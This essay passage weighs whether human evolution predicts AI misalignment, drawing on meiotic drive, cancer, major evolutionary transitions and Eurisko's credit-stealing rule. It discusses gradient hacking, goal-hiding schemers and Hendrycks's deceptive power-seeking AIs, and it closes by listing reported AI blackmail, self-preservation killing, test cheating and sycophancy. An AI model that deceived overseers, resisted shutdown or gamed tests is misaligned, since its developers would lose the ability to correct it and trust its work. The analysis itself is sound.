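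A simple model shows how much depends on those tools. Suppose one training run in four produces the intended goals, developers never reject a good system by mistake, and they start a new run whenever they detect a bad one. The system they release then has the intended goals 63% of the time if they detect 80% of bad systems, but only 29% of the time if they detect 20%. Gillen and Bensinger expect detection to fail for the faults that matter most, while MacAskill expects it to improve as weaker AI systems help to check stronger ones. Human evolution included no process of checking brains for the wrong goals and starting again, so we can't use it to estimate the detection rate.

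## When do genes and cells act against the organism that carries them?

Biology has many other cases in which a product of selection harms the larger whole it belongs to. Some genes spread through a population even though they leave their carriers with fewer offspring, and every cancer grows from cells that multiply in ways that harm the body. Writers on AI have cited both. If these are the same kind of failure as a person using contraception, the evolution argument has evidence from more than one species.

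### Genes that beat the coin toss

Mice, flies and people have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives one of the two. Each copy normally has a 50% chance of being passed on. Luck aside, a gene that follows this rule becomes more common only if it helps its carrier or the carrier's relatives to reproduce. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that instead spreads by raising its own transmission, even when this harms the organism. The word "selfish" describes this effect, since DNA has no motives. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, trace the first reports of such elements to the 1920s and call Austin Burt and Robert Trivers's *Genes in Conflict* (2006) the go-to source on the subject.

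Burt and Trivers sort these elements by method. Some interfere with rival copies, some get themselves copied more often than the rest of the genome, and some end up disproportionately in the cells that become eggs or sperm. The t-haplotype of house mice, a block of genes on chromosome 17, works by interference. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a male has the block on only one of his two copies of the chromosome, 90% to 100% of his pups inherit it. In all of the male's developing sperm, genes in the block appear to disrupt a protein that controls swimming. Another gene in the block protects only the sperm that carry it, so those sperm mostly recover while the rest swim badly.

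In the Segregation Distorter system of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a shortened duplicate of an ordinary gene makes a protein that kills sperm carrying a sensitive version of another stretch of DNA, called Responder. Chromosomes with the duplicate have an insensitive Responder, because otherwise the protein would kill the sperm that carry them. *Towards an improved understanding of molecular evolution* (2019) notes that the system occurs at low frequency in every natural population of the species. Biologists call such cases meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, although Segregation Distorter kills sperm only after that division.

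How much harm can a driver do and still spread? The simplest model has it acting in both sexes, as in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*. Suppose the average animal has two offspring. While the driver is rare, a carrier almost always has one copy of it and a mate with none. If the driver costs its carrier a share *s* of its offspring, the carrier has 2(1 − *s*) of them, and each inherits the driver with probability *k*. One copy in this generation therefore leaves

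2*k*(1 − *s*)

copies in the next, and the driver spreads if this number exceeds 1. For an ordinary harmless gene, *k* is 0.5 and *s* is 0, which gives exactly 1. With *k* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, a carrier has 1.4 offspring and 90% of them inherit the driver, which gives 1.26. The driver becomes ten times as common in ten generations, even though every carrier has 30% fewer offspring than its neighbours. If two copies are no worse than one, it goes on spreading until every animal has two. It then has no rivals left to beat, and the whole population is stuck with the 30% loss.

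With the same numbers, though, a driver that works in only one sex would slowly disappear. The t-haplotype shows no drive in females, as Trivers points out, so its average transmission is (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.7. If carriers had 30% fewer offspring, each copy would leave 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 copies. The t-haplotype survives because most of the harm falls on mice with two copies, which are sterile or die as embryos. While it is rare, carriers seldom mate with each other, so hardly any mice inherit two copies.

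As it spreads, more of them do. If a single copy is harmless and two are always lethal, the share of adults that carry the block stops rising at

1 − √((1 − *k*)/*k*)

which is two thirds when *k* is 0.9. By then a fifth of all embryos would be dying in every generation. In real populations, Presgraves and colleagues report, between 0% and about 30% of mice carry the block, so a single copy presumably does some harm as well. *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive* describes one likely cause. Males with a driver of this kind lose much of their working sperm, which reduces their fertility most when sperm from several males compete for the same eggs.

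### Other routes into the next generation

Transposable elements spread within a genome by copying themselves or moving. Most insertions do little damage, but one that lands in an important gene can cause haemophilia or cancer. According to *Individual Genetic Heterogeneity*, 45% of human DNA came from transposable elements. Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but its genome is about 100 times larger because it has accumulated so many of these elements.

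B chromosomes are extra chromosomes that an organism can do without. They occur in about 15% of species with complex cells, including animals and plants. Many get into more than their share of eggs or pollen. The botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote in 1945 that such chromosomes "need only be useful to themselves." In one grasshopper species, researchers have linked B chromosomes to lower egg production.

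In flowering plants, the conflict can arise because genes are passed on by different routes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a little DNA, which usually passes to the next generation only through seeds. Suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops a plant making pollen, and the plant uses the freed resources to produce 10% more seeds. The mutation then leaves 10% more copies. The plant's other genes used to be passed on equally through seeds and pollen. They gain 10% through seeds but lose everything through pollen, so they leave 45% fewer copies overall. In many species, those other genes have evolved "restorers" that switch pollen production back on.

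The same asymmetry exists in humans. If a mitochondrial mutation harms only sons, the harm does not reduce its spread, because sons would not have passed it on anyway. Ågren and Clark describe a mutation that causes a form of blindness mainly in men. One of the *Filles du roi*, young women sent from France to Quebec in the seventeenth century, carried it, and many of her descendants inherited it.

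All these elements can leave copies of themselves in a way that the rest of the genome cannot. Sex is important because it puts an element into new families. In a lineage that reproduces without sex, a harmful element stays with the same genes indefinitely, and lineages without it do better. Ågren and Clark therefore expect fewer selfish elements in such species, though they note that selection also works less efficiently in small populations.

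Nobody knows how common meiotic drive is. Presgraves and colleagues think biologists have found mainly the conspicuous cases, such as drivers that skew the sex ratio. A driver has no visible effect once it has spread to every copy of its chromosome in the population, or once other genes have silenced it. Its effect appears only when its carriers breed with a population that lacks the driver or the silencing genes.

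### Cancer as selection within a body

The cells of a body divide, pass on their mutations and differ in how fast they multiply, which is all natural selection requires. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a body as a cooperative system in which cells limit their own division, share resources and die when signalled to. A mutation that removes one of these restraints lets a cell leave more descendants than its neighbours. Some of those descendants acquire further mutations, perhaps one that helps them escape the immune system, and they in turn outgrow the rest.

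A cancer's gain is usually brief, because the tumour dies with its host and the next patient's tumour has to evolve from normal cells. A few cancers have escaped this limit. One that spreads between dogs during mating descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago, so its genome derives from that dog rather than from its current host. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer when they bite one another. Biologists first saw it in 1996, and it has since killed well over half of all devils. A second, unrelated facial cancer has also appeared and spreads among them. These tumours are now in effect parasites whose lineages outlast any one host.

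Compton and colleagues collected records from zoos and aquariums and found that, in most species, the great majority of animals with tumours had died before reaching their species' average lifespan. This does not fit well with the idea that cancer is another result of a changed environment, in which animals now live longer than their ancestors did.

### Do large animals get more cancer?

An elephant has far more cells than a mouse and lives much longer, so it has many more chances of producing a cell with the mutations that cause cancer. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) gives a rough formula in which cancer risk rises in proportion to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, because most cancers need five or six mutations. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so the formula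 makes their risk 1,000 × 30⁶, or roughly 700 billion, times as high. But the two species have broadly similar cancer rates. The epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to this puzzle, now known as Peto's paradox, in the 1970s.

Researchers have only recently had enough post-mortem records to compare cancer across many species, and their results conflict. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used records of 110,148 zoo mammals, most of them without a post-mortem, and found that body mass explained less than 1% of the variation in cancer deaths between species. Compton and colleagues found more tumours in heavier species. For malignant tumours alone, the journal version of their study, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), reports a link with body mass only after allowing for length of pregnancy, because species with long pregnancies have less cancer.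 *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used most of the same data but modelled the number of tumours instead of the percentage of animals with them, and found that malignant tumours increase with body size.

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Link with body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincze and colleagues | 191 mammal species, 11,840 post-mortem records | Deaths to which cancer contributed | No significant link |
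| Compton and colleagues | 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, 16,049 post-mortems | All tumours, and malignant ones separately | All tumours up 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weight |
| Butler and colleagues | 263 species from Compton's data | Number of tumours, allowing for the number of post-mortems | All tumours and malignant ones both increase |

The title of the Butler paper overstates its finding. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, points out that the reported increase in cancer is from about 2.5% to 7% of animals, across a calculated 3,000-fold range of body mass. If risk simply followed the number of cells, nearly all of the heaviest animals would have cancer. Compton's group made the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed* (2025), arguing that Peto's paradox was always about how little cancer increases with size,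 so a small increase doesn't resolve it.

A second disagreement, which is harder to settle, is about whether rapid changes in body size are linked to cancer risk. Butler and colleagues found less cancer than expected in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly, and took this as a sign that lineages that quickly became larger had evolved better defences. In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (2026), Compton, Boddy and colleagues analysed the data with a different statistical model and found no such link. They also object that the measure of size change doesn't distinguish lineages that shrank quickly from those that grew quickly.

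Small samples cause much of the trouble. Compton's data include species with as few as 20 post-mortems. If 5% of a species die with cancer, a sample of 20 will contain no cases 36% of the time. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed several of these datasets with methods that account for this uncertainty. In mammals, greater body mass was associated with more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, and both estimates were very imprecise. Both results could be true if large animals are better at surviving their tumours.

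None of these studies finds an increase close to the one expected from cell numbers alone. Selection on whole animals has evidently held back selection among their cells, much more strongly in elephants than in mice.

### Defectors that gain copies

The t-haplotype, the mitochondrial mutation and the tumour all do damage, but each leaves more copies of itself by doing so. A person who uses contraception leaves fewer copies of their genes, and no part of the person leaves more copies of itself. This seems to me the important difference, and it is easy to miss if every case is called misalignment.

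Further selection makes a rare driver more common and so increases the harm to the population, whereas further selection on people would tend to narrow the gap between human motives and fitness. The causes of the harm also differ. A driver is harmful in the conditions in which it evolved, and no learning is needed, while a taste for sugar served people well until sugar became cheap.

The evolution argument is about agents that come to want something other than what a process selected for. Drivers and tumours are conflicts between levels of selection, where success for a part and success for the whole require different things, so they don't count as further mismatches alongside the single human case. At the level of genes, the t-haplotype isn't a mismatch at all, because selection among genes favours transmission and the t-haplotype is extremely good at it. The aggressive laying hens are the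 same kind of case as the drivers, since each hen gained by injuring her neighbours.

Richard Dawkins suggested in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that an idea such as priestly celibacy could spread from mind to mind while reducing the number of children its holders have. Such an idea gains copies, much as a driver does, although its holders' genes do not. The preference for small families may have spread across Europe partly in this way. If so, part of the human divergence from fitness comes from a second selection process that acts on ideas, and that part tells us less about what a single training process would produce.

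### Gene drives and cancer in arguments about AI

One reader raised gene drives in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, during a dispute over whether selection favours relative frequency or total numbers. If relative frequency is what counts, the reader objected, a gene drive that cut a population from a million to ten but was present in all ten survivors would get a perfect score, though most people would call it a failure. The answer was that natural selection does not rule out such an outcome. Cannell replied that selection among larger groups builds up defences against genes like this.

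The figure of 1.26 supports the view that relative frequency is what counts. But that view also weakens the first premise of the evolution argument, because inclusive fitness is a single target only for genes that share a route into the next generation. A woman's sons each carry half of her ordinary genes and can pass some of them on, but they don't pass on her mitochondrial DNA. How much a son helps spread her DNA therefore depends on which DNA is counted. This changes little for humans in practice, because nearly all of our genes share a route.

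An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, by a writer with a doctorate in evolutionary biology, makes a more ambitious comparison. It discusses gradient hacking, in which a model, or part of one, influences how training changes it. The essay presents two forms of this as speculation. A model with its own goals might act to protect them from training, which the essay likens to a cancer that evades the immune system. Or part of a network might persist simply because it resists change, which the essay likens to meiotic drive.

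The comparison with meiotic drive fails for ordinary gradient descent. A driver spreads by taking more than its share of places in eggs and sperm, at the expense of rival versions of the gene. A network's parameters don't compete in this way, because training adjusts all of them together to improve one score. Developers then copy the whole network, so its parts are copied together or not at all. This resembles asexual inheritance, where selfish elements do worst. A part that survives because changing it would lower the score is contributing to the score, so it isn't a selfish element. A part that has no effect on the score may also survive, but without multiplying.

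A model that hid its goals from its developers would behave roughly like a cancer cell evading the immune system, but for a different reason. Cancer cells evade the immune system because the ones that failed to do so died. The model would be relying on what it had learned about its developers, and its goals would survive by earning the whole model a good score, not by outgrowing other parts of it. It would resemble the schemers that Carlsmith describes more than it would resemble cancer.

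The biology becomes relevant when a system does copy or promote its parts separately. A commenter on the essay gave the example of Eurisko, an early-1980s program that Douglas Lenat built to discover useful rules of thumb. Eurisko scored each rule's worth, and a rule could earn credit by helping to discover something valuable. One new rule quickly climbed almost to the maximum score of 999. Lenat found that whenever other rules produced a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Like a driver, it rose without contributing to the success it was credited with. The rules could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally moved a small part of the code to where they could not change it.

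## How did evolution bring competing parts into line?

Lenat moved a piece of code to where Eurisko's rules could not change it, which stopped them from getting false credit. Genes and cells work under similar restrictions that nobody designed. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and nearly all of them work for the body without leaving descendants in the next generation. If selection can make so many parts work together, the gap between human motives and fitness may be an exception, which would make it a poor basis for the evolution argument.

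Biologists call the events that produced such arrangements major transitions. In each one, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in 1995 and listed eight transitions, from the first enclosed molecules to human societies with language. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports that critics objected to including human societies, since people have not merged into a larger individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) applies a stricter test, which requires that members can no longer reproduce apart from the group and that conflict inside it is small enough to ignore. Animal bodies and honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither.

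### Closing the other routes

Genes were probably separate molecules inside primitive cells at first, and one that copied itself faster than its neighbours could crowd them out even if the cell suffered. Genes joined in a chromosome are copied together, so none can multiply faster than the others. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) calls the chromosome "a conflict-mediating institution". Joining genes also makes a daughter cell more likely to inherit all of them. If a cell has two separate copies of each of five essential genes, and each copy drifts at random into one of two daughter cells, a given daughter gets a full set only 24% of the time. Joining the five genes raises this to 75%.

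Sex brought the competition back, because an organism now had two versions of a gene and passed on only one to each offspring. Fair meiosis gives each version a roughly even chance of being passed on, which removes most of the opportunity to compete.

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another kind of cell. They still divide there, so two strains in one cell could compete to multiply fastest. In most species only one parent, usually the mother, passes them on, which keeps the strains apart and makes their spread depend on that parent's line. When that parent is the mother, mutations that harm only sons can still persist, because sons don't pass on their mitochondria.

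Some hosts pick up their partners afresh from their surroundings and rely more on punishment. Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, and a squid that uses glowing bacteria as camouflage gets rid of those that do not glow. West and colleagues count neither partnership as a major transition.

Nearly every animal body starts as one cell, and this does for cells what chromosomes do for genes. Suppose 1% of a parent's cells have a mutation that makes them multiply at the body's expense. If each offspring grew from 100 of the parent's cells, 63% of offspring would start with at least one mutant, usually among normal cells that it could exploit. If each grows from a single cell, 99% start with no mutants. In the other 1%, every cell is a mutant, so there are no normal cells to exploit.

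New mutations still arise as a body grows. Many animals limit the damage by separating a small group of cells, the germ line, from the rest early in development. Only these cells give rise to eggs or sperm, so a mutant liver cell may kill the animal but cannot pass its mutation to offspring.

### Families of insects

An insect colony is usually a family, so its members are less closely related than the cells of a body. Their relatedness depends on how many males the queen mates with. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so in many species a worker who never mates can still lay eggs that become sons. Her relatedness to her own child is 0.5. The table compares this with her other options, assuming that the queen has as many sons as daughters and that her mates are unrelated and father equal shares of the daughters.

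| Queen's mates | Worker's average relatedness to the queen's offspring | Siblings worth one child of her own | Relatedness to a brother | Relatedness to another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 1.82 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen has one mate, a worker passes on her genes equally well by raising a sibling or a child of her own, so selection favours helping if it is even slightly more productive. With ten mates, helping has to be almost twice as productive. But multiple mating also has an advantage, shown in the last two columns. Once the queen has more than two mates, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so genes for destroying other workers' eggs, a behaviour called worker policing, can spread. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and their workers police so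 efficiently that a worker gains little by laying eggs.

West and colleagues therefore think that some insects needed monogamy to form colonies and then multiple mating to suppress the conflicts that remained. Unresolved conflict is wasteful in *Melipona* bees, where between 5% and 14% of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use.

Policing is the exception, though. Within species, the major transitions happened in clones or monogamous families, where West and colleagues think there was little competition to repress. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, reviews the biologist Jacobus Boomsma's argument that resolving conflicts played almost no part in starting these transitions. Bourke agrees that this is true of bodies, but adds that cells could form them peacefully only because earlier changes had restrained transposable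 elements, drivers and mitochondria. Bourke thinks colonies had conflicts from the start, especially over which female would replace the founding queen.

### Were the first colonies monogamous?

Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality*, collected mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, in which some individuals help to raise others' young instead of their own. They placed the species on a family tree and inferred their ancestors' most probable mating habits. Eusociality had evolved nine times in these insects. In all eight lineages for which they had data, the ancestral queens mated with a single male.

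How strongly the eight-out-of-eight result supports the monogamy explanation depends on how common single mating was among insects that never formed colonies. The biologist E. O. Wilson pointed out in Scientific American that the study had no data on many such lineages. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2015) makes the same objection and compares monogamy with another shared trait. All eight lineages also descend from ancestors whose males came from unfertilised eggs, but this isn't evidence about what causes eusociality, because every other bee, wasp and ant does too. The chance of finding monogamy in all eight lineages by luck would be 0.4% if half of all the ancestral lineages had been monogamous, and 43% if 90% had been.

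The true figure may well be high. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, defends the importance of monogamy partly by saying that nobody has shown multiple mating to be more than occasional in several relevant groups of bees and wasps. That is a good reply to models that start from multiple mating, but it also makes monogamy in the eight ancestors less surprising. Another result from Hughes and colleagues is less affected by this problem. Queens with more than two effective mates occurred only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate, which suggests that heavy multiple mating came after workers could no longer leave to found colonies.

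The theory is also in dispute. Olejarz and colleagues modelled a gene that stops workers laying male eggs and found that it sometimes spreads when queens mate twice but not when they mate once. The outcome depends heavily on how productive a colony becomes as more of its workers stop laying. When queens mate once and workers initially produce all the males, a recessive gene of this kind can invade only if colonies with half their workers sterile are at least 20% more productive. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reanalysed the model to include genes that reduce egg-laying without stopping it, and concluded that monogamy does promote worker sterility.

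*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) combines a model with measurements from a paper wasp. In the model, helping could evolve even when mothers had two or three mates if colonies grew fast enough, but at the growth rate observed in the wasps, it could spread only when mothers had one mate. So monogamy probably made the transition to eusociality much easier without being strictly necessary.

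### Multicellular yeast in the laboratory

William Ratcliff and colleagues have watched yeast, which normally lives as single cells, begin to evolve towards multicellular bodies. Each day the researchers let a culture settle and used what sank fastest to start the next one. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the procedure selects for size. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021) says the procedure isn't meant to copy any particular cause in nature.

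Yeast clusters can appear within a week. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (2015) traces them to the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*, after which new cells stay attached to their mothers and form branching shapes like snowflakes. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base. Every new cluster therefore passes through a single-cell stage, and its cells are usually clones. This follows from the way the branches grow, so the yeast did not need a separate adaptation against cheats.

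*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (2017) reports the same result in a yeast species separated from the first by about 100 million years of evolution. Under the same kind of selection, all ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations, though single-celled free-riders persisted alongside them.

In longer experiments of 400 to 600 daily rounds, snowflake yeast evolved to be 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than its ancestor, according to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023). This required looser packing of cells, stronger bonds between them, and branches that tangle so that breaking a cluster means breaking many bonds at once. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* (2024) followed five populations through 600 rounds and linked some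 of the new forms to Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold.

The 2023 study also tested yeast that forms clumps from cells of different families. These clumps reached a visible size much more easily than clonal groups did, since their cells only had to become stickier. Clonal growth is supposed to have the advantage that selection can keep improving the group once cheats are no longer a problem, but the experiment was too short to test that.

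### The parliament of genes

A single-cell stage does not stop selfish genes that every cell inherits. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that the rest of the genome suppresses these genes, and compared it to a "parliament of genes". A selfish gene that harms the organism also hinders the spread of most of the organism's other genes, so a mutation in any of them that silences the selfish gene can become common without any coordination between genes.

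Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this happens. They considered elements that spread by distorting some trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Suppose such an element has reached every member of a population and costs each a share *c* of its offspring, while a gene that suppresses it costs a share *d*. While the suppressor is rare, each generation multiplies its frequency by

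(1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*)

so it spreads whenever *d* is smaller than *c*. If the distortion costs 10% and suppression 1%, the suppressor grows by a tenth every generation. If the distortion costs only 0.5%, the suppressor disappears and the distortion stays. Large distortions therefore provoke their own suppression while small ones survive. Small ones also tend not to stay small, because selection among distorters often favours stronger versions, which then cross the threshold.

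Suppressors take time to arise, so some distortion is usually present. Scott and West estimate the long-run average for distorters above the threshold as the full distortion multiplied by

θ/(1 − θ)

where θ is the share of the genome that gains from the distortion, and suppressors arise as often per gene as distorters do. In women, the X chromosomes and the DNA outside the nucleus would both gain from a bias towards daughters. Together they make up about 4% of the genome, so the average is about 4% of the full effect.

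The model leaves out transposable elements and any driver that spreads without distorting a trait, including Segregation Distorter in fruit flies. Leigh's reasoning may still apply to these. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 fly strains from one natural population and found that suppressors were widespread, which would explain why the driver stays rare. But suppression isn't guaranteed. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) discusses drivers that have persisted at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

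### Counting the successes

Unlike human evolution, the major transitions give us repeated cases, which we can compare to see which conditions go with alignment. By Szathmáry's count, multicellular life arose more than 20 times. West and colleagues find that bodies whose cells can't reproduce alone evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing, as in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. Where separate cells gather into a group, as slime mould cells do when food runs out, they have never lost the ability to live alone.

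The record of successes can't show how often those conditions are enough. Suppose 10,000 lineages of cells form clonal clusters and 20 of them become true bodies, while another 10,000 gather into mixed groups and none do. Every success would be clonal, but only one clonal lineage in 500 would have succeeded. Groups that cheats destroyed have left almost no trace, and a lineage that went back to living as single cells looks like one that never formed groups. Even among the successes, only plants, animals and fungi produced what Szathmáry calls "spectacular" forms.

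Slime moulds, *Melipona* bees and the squid's bacteria help a little, because they show cooperation that stopped short. The yeast experiments help more, because the researchers know how many populations they started with. But those experiments measure how often clusters form when researchers select for size every day, and a snowflake cluster is much simpler than an animal. The natural origins of multicellular life also overlap if Bourke is right that bodies could evolve only after earlier conflicts were settled. The separate origins in animals, plants and fungi would then share part of their explanation, and 20 origins would count as fewer than 20 independent cases.

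### Alignment without the right goal

The parts in these cases serve a larger whole without having acquired the right goal. A liver cell has no representation of the body's reproductive success, and a worker bee doesn't value inclusive fitness any more than a person does. They serve the whole because they share its genes, or because other routes to reproduction are closed. The cooperation of trillions of cells in a human body is therefore not evidence that selection, or gradient descent, can give agents the right goal. For the purposes of the evolution argument, aligned cells are no more a "match" than selfish drivers were a mismatch, and neither changes the estimate drawn from the single human case.

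The biology is relevant to groups of AI agents that developers score individually, as Muir's hens were judged before he selected whole cages. The evidence suggests that preventing members from succeeding separately from their group is more reliable than punishing those who do. Where punishment is the only option, Scott and West's threshold is a reason to expect cheating to persist whenever it does less damage than catching it would.

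Identical parameters are not enough reason to expect copies of a single model to cooperate. The cells of a body have nearly identical genes, but they cooperate because selection, over a very long time, favoured genes that made them help other carriers of the same genes. Copies of a model have no such history unless training scores them together. Even if they did cooperate perfectly, that would not align them with the people running them.

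The evolution argument is about one network trained on one score, and we can learn little about that case from the major transitions. The network's parameters don't compete, so there is no rivalry for chromosomes or policing to suppress. The open questions are which goal the whole network ends up with and how it behaves once conditions change. Body cells don't help answer them, because selection never had to give a cell a goal and never tested a cell that understood what it had been selected for.

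## Can the evolution argument be fitted to any outcome?

Researchers had an adaptive explanation for why one species of bluebird attacked its mates, and they found another when a second species did not. It was hard to see what result would have counted against their reasoning. Arguments from human evolution to AI can be fitted to different outcomes in the same way. Writers who accept much the same biology have variously concluded from it that AI systems will want things nobody trained them to want, that they will keep the goals their developers gave them, that they will have no interest in power, and that they will displace humans.

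### Opposite forecasts from the same history

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems' goals to diverge from what they were trained for, since people don't want inclusive fitness. Sotala expects them to diverge less, because selection favoured particular things such as food and sex, and people still pursue those. Cannell is optimistic because there are so many people.

The psychologist Steven Pinker sees evolution as a reason not to fear AI. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) continues a dispute about AI doom that goes back to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In that book, he argued that human intelligence comes with a wish to dominate rivals because competition shaped the human brain. A machine that people design has no such history, so its intelligence need not come with that wish.

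Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a fuller version. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal, so the taste stands in for selection. Heylighen regards an organism's values as a large collection of such stand-ins, which selection has refined until they track fitness well. Organisms compete for resources, so their values include a drive to take what others need. People, by contrast, keep the AI systems they find useful, which should produce something closer to a servant than a rival. The danger, on this account, is flattery, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can confirm a disturbed user's delusions.

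In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development with domestication, which they define as human control over an animal's reproduction. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry doesn't think commercial competition has to change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer, because an airline with a bad safety record loses customers.

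Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory of selection. AI systems meet the conditions for selection because they differ, developers build new systems from old ones, and companies copy successful designs. Hendrycks calls a system's rate of spread its fitness and expects the fittest systems to deceive people and seek power. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

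| Conclusion | Who | Mapping | Objective | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained goals will diverge | Yudkowsky and Soares | Selection is like training, and a person is like a trained model | Inclusive fitness | People want what selection favoured |
| Trained goals will hold up | Sotala | Selection is like training, and a person is like a trained model | The particular traits that selection favoured | People still pursue those things |
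| Alignment can succeed | Cannell | Selection is like training, and a human brain is like a trained model | The spread of human genes | There are many people |
| AI will lack a drive to dominate | Pinker, Boudry and Friederich, Heylighen | Developers and users choose as breeders do, and blind selection has no counterpart | Usefulness to people | The system serves its users |
| AI will become selfish | Hendrycks | Competition among companies and armies is like natural selection, and an AI system is like an organism | The spread of the system | The system spreads, even at human expense |

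Some of these forecasts could be true together. An AI with no innate drive to dominate might still have a goal its developers didn't intend, and might gather money and computers because they help with almost any goal. Heylighen also denies this, arguing that no physical machine could compute a realistic goal of the kind the scenario assumes. But a system doesn't need a complete theory of its goals to recognize that it can't finish a task if it is switched off.

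Boudry also accepts Hendrycks's conclusion, but only if people let very capable AI systems compete in a truly Darwinian environment where the most ruthless ones survive and reproduce. So they disagree mostly about whether people will keep controlling which systems get copied, and anyone can observe whether that happens.

The forecast of selfishness is harder to test, because Hendrycks defines selfishness by effects rather than motives. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job is often selfish in this sense. Ordinary software that replaced clerks would seem to qualify too, so the forecast is nearly certain to come true, and its success would be little evidence of what any system wants. The claim about lawbreaking agents is easier to test, since someone could record which agents companies adopt.

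The objective attributed to evolution is the easiest part of the argument to adjust. Sotala's moth breeder selected for paleness rather than fitness. Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, treats nature the same way, arguing that selection optimised people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and produced roughly what it selected for. Yudkowsky reaches the opposite conclusion by choosing an objective that no ancestor could have represented. Heylighen sees the same tastes and fears that Yudkowsky calls a failure as selection's requirements faithfully copied into the organism.

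Suppose a writer can choose among three objectives and two standards of success, which gives six readings of human history. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of making humans look like a failure, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%. The chance that at least one makes humans look like a success is also 98%. Real readings overlap, so the true figures are lower, but a writer who picks a reading after deciding on the conclusion will usually find one that supports it. Writers can avoid this by defending a reading on its own merits, as some do, before asking what it implies about AI.

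### The charge of explaining only afterwards

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint most bluntly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares explain data only after the fact and never make clear predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment well before language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two did not foresee these models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and when this happened they answered that their theory had always allowed for it.

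Yudkowsky and Soares do cite behaviour in real systems. Their online supplement lists six kinds:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
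- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The supplement presents these behaviours as just what one would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is recognisably human, since Hitler, for example, was a person. They think the list fits "human drives" better, and add that such behaviour is rare in both AI systems and people.

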